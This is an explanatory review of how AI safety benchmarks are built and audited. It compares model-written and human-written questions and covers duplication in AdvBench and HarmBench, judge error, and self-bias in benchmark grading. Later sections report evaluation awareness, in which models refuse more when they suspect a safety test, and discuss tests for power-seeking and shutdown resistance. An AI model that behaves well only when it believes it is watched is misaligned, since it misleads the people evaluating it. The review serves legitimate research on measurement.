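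Models can't take over all of the reading. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, the model judge refused to classify 0.5% of the responses, or about 16 of the 3,200, and the researchers left those unlabelled. To get complete results, a person would have had to read them, and a judge may be most likely to refuse the text that people would least want to read. Developers also still need staff who can face such material. Anthropic warned applicants for a job involving external policy and vendor relationships that they might encounter sexual, violent or "psychologically disturbing" content.

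The welfare argument is strongest for bulk labelling and much weaker as a reason to have no outside raters at all. If people had read all 60,000 answers in *IndicSafe*, they would have done 20 times as much reading. But Tan and colleagues had at least two people read each of 2,869 answers, while limiting daily exposure and letting them skip items. A project with a few hundred answers to check could offer the same protections at much lower cost.

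### Leaks into training and the case for publishing

Developers train models on large amounts of web text, which can include published benchmarks. A model may then learn to refuse the published requests without becoming any safer on new ones. Suppose a model refuses 80% of new harmful requests but all of those it saw in training. If 200 of a benchmark's 500 requests had leaked, the model would score 88%, and readers could not tell from the score that the leak had raised it.

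Leaked answers could do more damage than leaked questions, because they would expose a model trained on them to examples of complying with harmful requests as well as to the harmful content. Restricting access to the answers therefore protects future models as well as readers.

A model may benefit from seeing items similar to those in a test, even if it has never seen the exact test items. Thomas and colleagues gave models five worked examples from the same datasets as the test questions, but not the questions themselves. The models' combined score for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones rose from 0.358 to 0.695. The examples appeared only in the prompt, so the study did not test leakage into training data. The score is relative to the other results in the study, and the examples may simply have made the task clearer. Still, Thomas and colleagues warn that the shared source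 may have inflated the gain. Training on a published dataset could give a model a similar advantage on new questions written in the same way.

A team can easily replace leaked test items by asking the model that wrote them for another batch, but the same model with the same instructions will probably write similar questions. The team can learn more by dividing the items at random and publishing only half. If a new model does much better on the published half, it has probably seen those items. However, outsiders can't check the hidden half for mistakes.

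Such checks are a strong reason to publish. Land and Bikel could find the mislabelled checkers question, and other researchers could find the harmless requests in SORRY-Bench, because they had access to the items. Publishing can also reduce how much harmful text people produce, since later teams can reuse existing queries, as *You Shouldn't Have Asked* did.

For most harmful queries, these benefits probably outweigh the risk of misuse, because a reader learns so little from them. The case is harder for harmful answers, because outsiders can't check whether a judge graded them correctly without seeing them. Thomas and colleagues published their prompts and code but removed the answers that anyone disputing a "compliance" label would need.

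Gated access allows those checks while keeping the answers off the open web, but somebody has to decide who gets access. Longpre and colleagues worried that AI companies would favour researchers who shared their values. A benchmark team could have a similar conflict of interest if a critic asked for the answers to show that its labels were wrong. Written criteria for access, or an outside body to decide on requests, would make it harder for the team to turn that critic away.

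## Comparisons of model-written and human-written questions

Public access also let researchers compare model-written questions with human-written ones. The best-documented case starts with *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), in which Perez, Ringer and colleagues had language models write 154 sets of questions about how models behave. Most of the questions ask about a model's opinions, personality or aims and are not harmful queries. The usual score is the share of answers that show a particular trait.

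For 133 of the sets, the team described a trait and asked a model for statements that someone with the trait would agree with and statements they would reject. As with AdvBench, each statement's label came from the request used to generate it. A second model then estimated how well each statement fitted its label, and the team kept the statements with the most confident estimates. Researchers test a model by showing it each statement and asking whether it would say the same, yes or no.

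Crowdworkers checked samples from the 133 sets and found 95.7% of the examples correctly labelled. Across the whole project they agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels, sometimes more often than for comparable questions written by people. Because these raters were outsiders, the check is stronger than SALAD-Bench's review by its own authors. The filter probably helped, because it removed statements that the second model was unsure about. It would also have removed borderline statements, which may best distinguish one model from another.

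Another 16 sets of multiple-choice questions cover risks from advanced AI, such as a model seeking power or resisting being shut down. For each set, a model wrote questions after seeing examples by the researchers, and in a separate request a model chose which answer showed the trait. The 95.7% figure doesn't cover these sets. Crowdworkers also wrote questions on the same 16 topics, which they didn't do for the other 133 sets. People wrote about a third of the roughly 24,500 questions, and models wrote the rest.

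### The same 16 topics, two years later

In 2024, another group of researchers put human-written and model-written questions to GPT-3.5 and to Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. If both sets measured the same trait equally well, a model should show the trait at about the same rate on each. On average, the rates differed by 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Haiku. The largest gap was on power-seeking, where Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

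The researchers ran the questions four times, and in 14 of the 16 topics the difference was too large to be explained by variation between runs. Chance in the selection of questions can't explain much of the difference either, because with about 1,500 questions per topic, it would typically shift the difference by only two or three points.

The text of the model-written and human-written questions also differed. The researchers converted the power-seeking questions into embeddings (numbers that represent meaning, as in SALAD-Bench's duplicate check) and trained a simple classifier on them. It could tell model-written from human-written questions with 99% accuracy, although the researchers found this hard when they read a random sample. Always guessing "model-written" would have been right about two-thirds of the time if this topic had the same proportion of model-written questions as the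 whole collection.

Some of that separation may come from layout. The human-written questions had a consistent format and ended with a cue for the answer, while the model-written ones used varied headings and never included the cue. Model-written questions also always had two options, while some human-written ones had as many as eight. If only one option counted as power-seeking, a model that picked at random would choose it half the time with two options and one time in eight with eight, so it would look less power-seeking on the human-written set.

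The model-written datasets also contained plain errors. Some answer options came with a hint about which one to pick, some items had no question, and some questions appeared ten or more times. The answer keys for power-seeking and wealth-seeking were inverted, so they counted the cautious answer as the worrying one. If the most striking result, Haiku's 88% on power-seeking, was calculated with an inverted key, the corrected figure is 12%. Haiku would then look slightly less power-seeking on the model-written questions than on the human-written ones, with a gap of 13 points instead of 63.

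GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model used as a judge, rated the model-written questions higher than the human-written ones. It scored every question from 1 to 10 for relevance, correct labels and freedom from distracting side issues. The model-written questions averaged 8.1, the examples written by Anthropic's researchers 7.5, and the human-written questions 7.2. As a usual precaution, the team chose a judge from a different company than the model that wrote the questions. Under the scoring guide, the highest marks went to questions that put the model in a realistic situation instead of asking directly what it wanted. The scores therefore reflect one particular idea of a good question, and a high average can hide a minority of faulty questions.

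The researchers then had newer models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, write new questions from the original examples and definitions, and told them to cover common topics taken from the human-written questions. The gap in answer rates fell to 2–3 points, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 99% to 70%. Newer models alone didn't narrow the gap this much; the topics also had to match. The researchers dropped the topic instructions for their final, improved sets because the human-written questions had left out topics worth testing, so the 2–3 point figure doesn't apply to those sets.

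### Correct labels, different results

A label records which answer shows the trait, but not how likely a model is to give that answer. For example, one question might ask a model whether it would seize control of a government, and another whether it would chair a committee. Both concern power, and "yes" can be the correct label for both, but most models would answer them differently.

Suppose a model says yes to 10% of drastic questions and 90% of mild ones:

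overall rate = (share of drastic questions × 10%) + (share of mild questions × 90%)

The model scores 26% if 80% of a set's questions are drastic, and 74% if 80% are mild. The 48-point gap comes entirely from the mix of questions, and a reviewer who checked every label in both sets would find no mistakes. Similarly, a set of mostly blatant harmful requests will usually produce more refusals than a set of subtle ones.

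Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, found this pattern in a more controlled comparison, though with reading tests instead of safety tests. They had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of the datasets CondaQA, which tests whether a reader understands negation, and DROP, which tests reasoning about quantities. Sixteen language-technology researchers then judged whether the new or the original questions and edits better met the instructions for each dataset. They preferred the model's work in most categories, but preferred the human version of one kind of edit in DROP.

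Gill and colleagues compared difficulty using only the generated questions that one of them had judged valid and for which at least two of three paid annotators gave the same answer. Most models still scored higher on the generated questions than on the originals. On DROP, GPT-4o scored 61.7 on the original questions and 84.8 on the generated ones. They suggest that the generating model followed the instructions closely and wrote simpler text, while people interpreted the instructions more freely and added flourishes that made the questions harder.

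An easier test can still be useful if it ranks models correctly. The five models came in the same order on both versions of the DROP questions, but not on CondaQA. CondaQA's strictest score credits a model only when it answers a question correctly for all four versions of a passage. On this score, Meta's Llama 3.3 came first on the original data with 51.2% and last on the generated data with 36.4%. The percentages fit sets of 43 and 44 questions, which would mean Llama got 22 and 16 right. These numbers are too small to be confident about the fall from first to last, but the result does show that valid items alone don't guarantee the same ranking.

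Label checks on harmful text have the same limit. *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026) used simulated personas to generate harmful comments for testing automatic detectors. On a sample of 100 generated comments, annotators told harmful from harmless with 88.8% accuracy on average, and their majority vote was right 96% of the time. This is good evidence that the labels make sense to people, but it doesn't show that a detector would miss the same share of real users' comments as of generated ones.

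### Limit testing

When two question sets give different results, at least one of them misrepresents the trait as a whole, but the gap alone doesn't show which. The 63-point gap would look the same if the crowdworkers had chosen unusually alarming scenarios, if the model had chosen unusually mild ones, or if someone had reversed the answer key. It would be a mistake to assume the human-written set is correct, because it has lower quality scores and is missing topics.

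The 2024 group therefore devised limit testing, a check that needs no human-written set for comparison. They give a model the definition of a trait and tell it to answer every question in the way that shows the trait most, then repeat the questions and tell it to show the trait least. If the questions are clear and the answer key is correct, a capable model should score 100% the first time and 0% the second.

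A narrower range of scores suggests a problem with the questions. When the group looked at model-written questions that had failed this check, they often found them confusing, mislabelled or so unethical that the model refused to answer. The check should also catch an inverted answer key, because a model trying to seek as much power as possible would then score close to 0%.

The group tested the original and new question sets on GPT-4o mini. The new sets had wider ranges for most topics, but some did worse, especially those about self-awareness. In these, the answer meant to show a lack of self-awareness was often a claim that a human would make, such as loving spicy food, and the model didn't choose it even when told to, so the narrow range reflected the model's training more than a wrong label.

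The result also depends on how well the model understands the trait and the instruction. For some sets, automatically refining the instruction widened the range by up to 35 points. A failed limit test is therefore a good reason to read a question but not enough reason to delete it. The method suits tests of tendencies rather than knowledge. In a knowledge test, the model is already meant to do its best, and telling it to be "maximally self-aware" won't help it describe an architecture it has no information about.

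Limit testing shows that a question can separate opposite behaviours, but not that it resembles anything a user would ask or that the mix of questions is right. In the example above, a model could score 0% or 100% on both the drastic and mild sets when instructed to, and its scores on the two sets could still differ by 48 points when it answers normally.

### Comparisons on harmful queries

Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NodeSyn*, tested four unnamed commercial models on requests about medical advice and self-harm, which a model should handle with care. They compared three sets: human-written text from published datasets, a "generic" set that a model wrote from ordinary instructions, and a set written with their own NodeSyn method.

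NodeSyn gives the writer much more detailed instructions. A model trained on 2,576 expert-written examples divides a subject into three levels of increasingly specific topics. Another model searches for published sources on those topics and extracts details such as the country and the social groups affected. The instructions combine a specific topic with these details, a type of user and a purpose.

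A model judge graded the answers. For medical advice, an answer failed if it contained no disclaimer. For self-harm, it failed if the judge rated it "harmful" or "risky". The table gives the failure rates.

| Subject and model | Human-written | Generic model-written | NodeSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, Model A | 20.28% | 9.00% | 26.74% |
| Medical advice, Model B | 31.80% | 5.10% | 32.29% |
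| Medical advice, Model C | 17.51% | 6.90% | 31.25% |
| Medical advice, Model D | 24.88% | 5.10% | 28.82% |
| Self-harm, Model A | 15.92% | 14.00% | 25.49% |
| Self-harm, Model B | 8.93% | 2.00% | 15.88% |
| Self-harm, Model C | 1.93% | 2.25% | 9.89% |
| Self-harm, Model D | 4.76% | 2.00% | 14.62% |

On medical advice, the four models failed 23.6% of the human-written questions on average, but only 6.5% of the generic ones. A team using only the generic set would have judged the models much safer and ranked them differently, since Model B did worst on the human-written questions but tied for best on the generic ones. On self-harm, the human-written and NodeSyn sets ranked the models in the same order, with C safest and A least safe, even though NodeSyn produced far more failures.

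The error from using model-written questions doesn't always go in the same direction. The generic questions made the models look safer than the human-written ones did, whereas the published power-seeking figures made Haiku look more worrying on model-written questions. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of points therefore can't correct for model authorship. The NodeSyn results also suggest that what a team gives the writer matters more than whether the writer is a model. Rashid and colleagues read the queries and found the human-written and NodeSyn ones more nuanced and implicit than the generic ones, which may explain why models failed more often on them.

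The sources differ in other ways, however. Rashid and colleagues didn't match the topics across the sets. For the human-written self-harm data, they cite work on detecting suicidal thoughts in social media forums, so some of that text may not have been addressed to a chatbot. The medical measure is also narrow. An answer with a disclaimer passes even if it gives specific medical instructions, and a harmless general question may not need a disclaimer.

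The judge also adds uncertainty, since human reviewers found errors in 60 of 700 sampled cases (8.57%). This error rate is higher than most of the failure rates on the generic medical set, so small differences between models on that set mean little. The 17-point gap between the human-written and generic medical sets is harder to explain by judge error, though the judge could have made more mistakes on one set than the other.

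NodeSyn's higher failure rates don't prove that its questions are better. The team set out to find failures, and a question set can produce more of them because it is more realistic, more difficult or more ambiguous. Any of these could explain why a guard model (a classifier that screens text for safety) passed 56.35% of the NodeSyn self-harm queries as safe, compared with 13.69% of the human-written ones. Rashid and colleagues see this as a weakness in the guard model, which may miss subtle risks. But some of the queries it passed may have been harmless, and people would have to label them to determine how many.

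### Rewriting real posts

In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a user asks for an ordinary task, such as a translation or a summary, but supplies harmful text to work on. They found almost no difference between human-written and model-written text.

Their main dataset is entirely model-written. An uncensored model called CatMacaroni wrote 100 questions in each of ten harmful categories, and the team kept 50 per category after removing poor or repetitive ones. The same model then wrote five answers to each question. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 1,357 of the 2,500 answers as harmful. Two annotators read 400 of these and, after discussing their disagreements, labelled all 400 harmful.

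To see whether synthetic text affected the results, Chu and colleagues took 200 posts from the message board 4chan that the classifier had flagged as harmful and had uncensored models rewrite them with as little change in meaning as possible. The classifier still flagged 184 of the rewrites. The team used these and their original posts to test nine models on nine tasks. The score is the average number of tasks, out of nine, in which a text led to a harmful response.

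The nine models scored nearly the same on the real posts and the rewrites. GPT-5.2 averaged 3.266 on the real posts and 3.199 on the rewrites, and Qwen3, an open model, averaged 4.905 and 4.972. No model's averages differed by more than 0.1, and the models ranked in the same order on both versions. Chu and colleagues report no significant differences but don't name a statistical test or give margins of error. The small gaps are better evidence that the two kinds of text are equivalent than the lack of significance, which wouldn't prove it.

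Rewriting is an easier case than inventing, because the original post already fixes the topic, target and severity, and the model chooses only the wording. A model that invents a text chooses all four, and its tendencies can change the mix of the whole dataset. The pairs are therefore good evidence that machine wording made little difference here, but much weaker evidence about the 1,357 texts in the main dataset, which CatMacaroni invented.

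The selection of pairs also favoured agreement. It excluded sixteen rewrites that the classifier no longer flagged, and these may have changed the most. The study also used the same classifier to judge the models' responses, so a harm it tends to miss could be absent from both the texts and the scores. Finally, unlike a post, which is material for a task, a harmful query is a request, and rewording it can change how openly it states the user's purpose. A model may respond to that change even if the topic stays the same.

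### Real use as a standard

When two question sets give different results, a team can check which one better predicts what happens with real users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this. The OpenAI team took past ChatGPT conversations without identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. A grading model counted the unwanted replies. After the new model's release, the team applied the same grader to real conversations and compared the rates.

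They also made predictions from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real user prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. For types of prohibited content whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, predictions from the replayed conversations got the direction of the change right 92% of the time. Predictions from the Challenging Prompts were right 54% of the time, only slightly better than chance. People wrote the prompts in both sets, so authorship can't explain the difference. Prompts written by real users can still be a poor guide to ordinary use if they were chosen for difficulty.

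Human authorship doesn't make a test look like real use, either. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from evaluations or real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the conversations from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real ones. The tests included AIME, a mathematics competition written by people for people. GPT-5.2 relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. None of the tests was a standard refusal benchmark, so the exact figures may not apply to harmful queries.

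Outside researchers who can't replay OpenAI's private conversations can use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right about which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. This accuracy is modest, but it gives teams without private data some way to check whether a human-written or a model-written set of questions is closer to real use.

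The method works poorly for rare harms. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. A team studying such failures still has to write questions about them or have a model write them, and ordinary conversations will contain too few cases to show whether the human-written or model-written questions are better.

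## Audits of repetition and unrealistic wording

Comparing two question sets shows whether they give different results, but it often doesn't show why. An audit of a finished dataset can reveal some of the reasons, such as prompts that repeat one another or are unlike anything a user would write. AdvBench and HarmBench are the obvious datasets to audit because many later ones borrowed from them.

### Near-duplicates in AdvBench

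A model wrote most of AdvBench by imitating human-written examples, five at a time from a pool of 50. In an early count, 24 of the 520 prompts were slight variations on one request about bombs, another 19 mentioned insider trading, and 17 mentioned a government database.

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026), of the data-labelling company Labelbox, measured the repetition more systematically. They converted each prompt into an embedding and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair. Unlike the word weights in *Jailbroken*, embeddings should also match paraphrases such as "Write a guide to mending a bicycle tyre" and "Give me a tutorial on fixing a flat on my bike".

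A prompt counted as a duplicate if its similarity to at least one other prompt reached a chosen threshold. At 0.99, which catches almost exact copies, over 11% of AdvBench's prompts were duplicates. The share was over 45% at 0.95 and about 89% at 0.85. No threshold is standard, so Golchin and Wetter ran the same check on 520 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. At 0.85, nearly 94% of those problems were unique, compared with about 11% of AdvBench's prompts.

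AdvBench contains more different requests than the 57 counted in the 11% figure, because each group of duplicates also contributes one. Golchin and Wetter kept one prompt from each group at a threshold of 0.9 and had 207 left, or 40% of the original set.

The mathematics problems are an imperfect baseline because each tells a short story with its own people and objects, while AdvBench's prompts are single commands that often start with the same few verbs. Shared openings can raise all the similarity scores. Golchin and Wetter chose their embedding model partly to limit this effect, but the model may not have removed it fully. Some of the gap at 0.85 could therefore come from the difference in format, though the matches at 0.95 and 0.99 are harder to explain that way.

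Two prompts can also be very similar and still test different things. A question about opening the lock on one's own shed differs by a word or two from one about a neighbour's shed, but a model should treat them differently. A team that removes duplicates automatically could delete one of these prompts, so someone should read the matched pairs first.

### HarmBench and the question of authorship

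HarmBench's standard set of 200 prompts is much less repetitive. At a threshold of 0.85, 16% of the prompts (about 32) were duplicates, compared with 3.5% of a mathematics sample of the same size. At the slightly higher threshold of 0.9, Golchin and Wetter found no duplicates and kept all 200 prompts.

Model authorship may not explain the difference between 89% and 16%. *HarmBench* (2024) reports that several of its authors wrote the prompts by hand, and that GPT-4 only summarised four AI companies' usage policies to guide them. They also went through the prompts several times to remove or change requests that people might make for good reasons.

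But HarmBench modelled its standard prompts on earlier datasets, including AdvBench, so it isn't a clean example of what people write unaided, and some of its repetition may come from those datasets. Larger sets also tend to have a slightly higher share of duplicates, because each prompt has more chances to match another. Among the mathematics problems, the share rose from 3.5% in the sample of 200 to about 6% in the sample of 520.

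AdvBench's collection method could explain much of the remaining repetition. A model wrote the prompts in about fifty rounds, each time imitating five examples from the same small pool, and people working that way might repeat themselves too. A team can also remove repetition from model-written text, as the *Jailbroken* team did when it discarded nearly a third of GPT-4's prompts. The audit is good evidence that AdvBench is repetitive, but weak evidence that models write more repetitively than people.

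### What repetition costs

Repetition gives some requests more weight than others. Suppose a model refuses everything in AdvBench except the request that appears in 24 versions. Its failure rate is 24 out of 520, or 4.6%. If the dataset had 207 prompts and only one version of that request, the rate would be 0.5%. The higher rate mostly reflects how many versions of the same request the writing model produced.

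Repetition also makes a score less precise than the number of prompts suggests. If a model refuses one prompt, it will probably refuse a near-copy, so the second result adds little information. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from statistics:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of prompts, m is the average size of a cluster of similar prompts, and r is the correlation between a model's results on prompts in the same cluster. Near-copies are as informative as unrelated prompts if r is 0, and each cluster counts as a single prompt if r is 1.

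Suppose AdvBench's 520 prompts came in pairs, with a correlation of 0.8 within each pair. The effective sample size would be 520 / 1.8, or about 289. For a model that refuses half the prompts, the 95% margin of error, 1.96 × √(0.25 / n), would grow from 4.3 to 5.8 percentage points.

Assuming clusters of two may underestimate the loss in effective sample size. Golchin and Wetter's 207 groups contain about 2.5 prompts each on average, which at the same correlation gives an effective size of about 235 and a margin of 6.4 points. The loss would be larger still if the groups vary widely in size, because one cluster of 24 reduces the effective size more than twelve pairs do. The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption, but a team could estimate it from its own results by checking how often a model responds the same way to near-copies. Kaur notes that developers' reports almost never include this figure.

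The same problem arises when a team draws several answers to each prompt. Kaur's example is the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic reported failures on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had drawn five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but didn't report how many were harmful. Users receive individual answers, so they would care about the share of answers that were harmful.

Many studies use only part of a dataset. Beyer and colleagues list evaluations that used as few as 40 or 50 prompts, often without explaining how the researchers chose them. Repetition is a fairly small concern when the subset is random, although Golchin and Wetter worry that a subset could contain many prompts from the same group. If all 520 prompts came in pairs, a random 50 would include only about two complete pairs. The subset's size is a much bigger problem, since 50 prompts give a margin of error of about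 14 percentage points even without repetition.

### Alarming words

Golchin and Wetter also criticise the vocabulary of AdvBench and HarmBench. They combined the text of the two benchmarks, removed common words, and found the 40 most frequent single words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases. The results included "steal", "commit identity theft" and "without getting caught". They call such expressions "triggering cues", including ones such as "step-by-step" that are alarming only as part of a harmful request.

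They argue that people with bad intentions usually hide them, so a prompt that announces its purpose is unrealistically easy to refuse. A model could pass by associating certain words with refusal, without working out what its answer would help someone do. Relying on such words would also help explain why models refuse some harmless questions in XSTest, such as those about "killing" time.

A list of frequent phrases is weak evidence that a benchmark's wording is unrealistic. Any dataset about crime will contain the names of crimes, and the list doesn't show how often real wrongdoers use the same words. The behaviour of the tested models is better evidence. When Golchin and Wetter changed the wording of the prompts but kept the intent, refusal rates fell sharply in all ten models they tested. An AI model judged whether each answer still served the original intent, so the size of the fall depends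 partly on its judgements.

Critics of the blunt wording also overlook what the datasets were for. HarmBench's prompts describe harmful behaviours, and in a full test a separate attack method turns each description into the text that the model receives. The AdvBench team likewise wrote its prompts for research on jailbreaks. Blunt wording makes sense in a description of an attacker's goal, but it becomes a problem when another team sends the descriptions to a model unchanged and treats the refusal rate as a measure of safety in real use.

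### Comparison with real user requests

Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the user queries. Measured with embeddings, similarity was 0.19 among the benchmark prompts and 0.055 between those prompts and the queries. A word-based comparison gave almost the same figures, 0.18 and 0.057.

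Kaur's similarity of 0.19 appears to be an average over all pairs of prompts, most of which concern different topics. A prompt needs only one close match to count as a duplicate, even if it has nothing in common with the other 518. The low average therefore probably doesn't contradict Golchin and Wetter's results, even though both audits used the same embedding model.

The gap between benchmarks and user queries is unsurprising, because most people don't ask chatbots for help with crimes. Kaur acknowledges that the sample represents ordinary use, and that the benchmarks could still be close to what attackers write. To check that, researchers would need a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of none, and considers building one more important than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

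Beyer and colleagues suggest manually searching logs such as WildChat for people seeking harmful information and for harmless requests that a model wrongly refused. This is slow, but an automatic search could bias the sample. A classifier that reacts to alarming words will mostly find requests that contain them, making real users look as blunt as the prompts in AdvBench. The flagged prompts in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* have this limitation. They suggest that real users do send openly harmful requests, but they can't be used to estimate how many others word theirs more carefully.

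### Whether models recognise the tests

A model may also recognize from an artificial prompt that it is being tested, and might then behave more cautiously than it would with a real user. Researchers call this ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness".

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to distinguish test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They then applied their best probe to four sets of deception tests. It classified 100%, 94% and 81% of the prompts in three sets as tests, but only 37% in the fourth, which has short prompts about fairly realistic situations. In the two sets with the highest rates, the researchers had analysed dialogues scripted by another model. The probe also made mistakes, such as classifying some real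 users' mathematics questions as tests.

Models often rely on format to recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 37 open models could tell test conversations from real use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, and people scored 0.819. On prompts whose format no longer revealed their purpose, the best model score fell to 0.622. Newer commercial models may do much better, as GPT-5.2 did in OpenAI's study.

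Larger models may be better at recognising tests, but how much better depends on how researchers measure it. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reports that this awareness, measured from the internal activity of 15 models, increases steadily with model size. Nayan and colleagues measured it from models' answers and found that size had only a weak effect, while training to follow instructions had a stronger one.

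Recognising a test matters for a benchmark only if it changes what a model does. Nayan and colleagues gave HarmBench's 200 standard prompts to 35 models and found that the models complied with 18.0% of them on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the researchers added that a grader would assess the response, but it fell further, to 12.2%, when they said that the situation was real. The models may simply have become more careful after any reminder that their answers mattered.

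*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) found a larger effect in four models tested in English and five Indian languages. A cue that signalled a safety test raised refusal of harmful prompts by 13.8 points and of harmless prompts by 3.9. A model that recognises a test could therefore look safer on harmful prompts and slightly more prone to over-refusal on harmless ones. But both experiments used cues that announced the test, and AdvBench's prompts contain no such cue. The experiments therefore show how recognition could change a score, but not how often a blunt prompt leads a model to recognise a test.

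Some models write that they may be being tested even without such a cue. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They did so in 12.6% to 51.8% of runs, depending on the model and the safety benchmark.

In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) compared refusals with and without such remarks. They ran Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, 500 times on each of 55 harmful prompts chosen because they aroused the most suspicion.

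| What the model wrote in its reasoning | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| No mention of a test | 34.7% |
| Suspected a test of its abilities | 42.6% |
| Suspected a test of its safety | 79.8% |

The gap between the first and last rows is still about 35 points when each prompt counts equally, so it isn't mainly due to some prompts being more suspicious than others. But a model that is already likely to refuse may be more likely to mention a safety test. Zhuang and Aranguri also tested cause and effect experimentally, but their paper gives contradictory accounts of the direction of the result. Qwen3-32B may be unusual, too. In a comparison of eight open models on four benchmarks, answers shifted by at most 3.7 points when a model mentioned a test, and Qwen3-32B accounted for most of the shift on safety.

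Feng and colleagues suppressed the internal activity associated with remarks about tests in another open model, QwQ-32B. The model refused less often, but the loss of the remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals. About half of the drop came from parts of the same activity that promote refusal directly. Mentioning a test and refusing may therefore share a cause, in which case deleting the remark would have little effect on refusals.

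The effect could still distort comparisons over time. According to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, the rate of such remarks roughly doubled between two versions of an open model that differed only by about three weeks of extra reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers). If the remarks come with more refusals, the newer version could score better on an old benchmark without being safer with real users.

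Human-written tests have these problems too. People wrote HarmBench's prompts and some of the tests that GPT-5.2 recognised. To show that model authorship makes a safety test easier to recognise, researchers would have to compare model-written and human-written prompts on the same topics and in the same format.

### Blunt prompts as a minimum check

Blunt prompts can still expose an unsafe model, because a model that helps with openly harmful requests has a safety problem even if a more careful attacker would word them differently. Golchin and Wetter tested models on the original wording after removing AdvBench's duplicates. A fast version of xAI's Grok 4 gave unsafe answers to 17.9% of the AdvBench prompts and 36% of the HarmBench prompts, while GPT-4o gave them to 0% and 0.5%.

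A model that complies with an AdvBench request may do little harm. A HarmBench author searched Google for 20 random AdvBench requests and found that half were easy to answer that way. AdvBench therefore measures a model's willingness to help with harmful requests better than it measures how much that help would add.

A perfect score is less informative than a high failure rate. Kaur calculates that if a model fails none of 520 independent prompts, its true failure rate is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. GPT-4o's perfect score covers only the 207 prompts that remained, so the same calculation gives a limit of about 1.4%. This limit applies only to prompts like those in AdvBench, and not to prompts with other wording unless someone shows that the failure rates on the two are linked.

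Williams and colleagues, who replayed real conversations at OpenAI, still describe traditional tests as crucial for stress-testing and rare risks. But blunt prompts are a poor way to rank models that refuse nearly all of them. On the 207 AdvBench prompts, Google's Gemini 3 Pro failed four and Claude Sonnet 3.7 failed five.

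## Experiments on whether a benchmark favours the model that wrote it

When scores are that close, a slight advantage for the model that wrote the test could determine which model comes first. Researchers call this advantage self-bias and have studied it mainly in tests of skill, such as translation and mathematics.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had three models write, take and mark translation tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in each of four languages: Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written a text graded the translations from 1 to 6. Some graders are more generous than others, so the team ranked the translations of each text by grade, with 1 as the best. Translations with equal grades share a rank, so the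 average ranks are all below 2.

self-bias = average rank on the model's own benchmark − average rank on the other models' benchmarks

A negative number means that the model does better on its own benchmark. Claude's average rank was 1.123 on its own benchmark, 1.564 on Gemini's and 1.782 on GPT-4.1's:

1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782) / 2 = −0.550

Claude, Gemini and GPT-4.1 each came first on their own benchmark, and Claude came last on the other two. A team that used only one of these models to write and grade the test would therefore have ranked that model first.

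The formula probably exaggerates each model's self-bias, because the benchmarks it uses for comparison are biased too. GPT-4.1's benchmark favours GPT-4.1, which lowers Claude's rank there and widens the gap with Claude's rank on its own benchmark. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only relative preference. Human rankings of the same translations would show how much of the gap comes from each benchmark's bias.

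### Separating writing from grading

To isolate the effect of writing the texts, the team kept the model-written texts but scored the translations with MetricX-QE, a translation metric that isn't based on any of the three models. To isolate the effect of grading, they had the models grade translations of human-written texts.

| Average self-bias | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
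| Grading only, on human-written texts | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Writing and grading | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

All three models showed significantly more self-bias when they did both the writing and the grading than when they did only the writing. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two sources of bias compound each other, but Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed less self-bias when they did both than when they only graded. That comparison is loose because the texts were different.

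Replacing each model's own grades with the independent metric removed about five-sixths of Claude's self-bias and half of Gemini's, but only a fifth of GPT-4.1's. Using a judge from another company, the usual precaution, can therefore leave some of the bias in place, because the model that wrote the benchmark still chose the questions.

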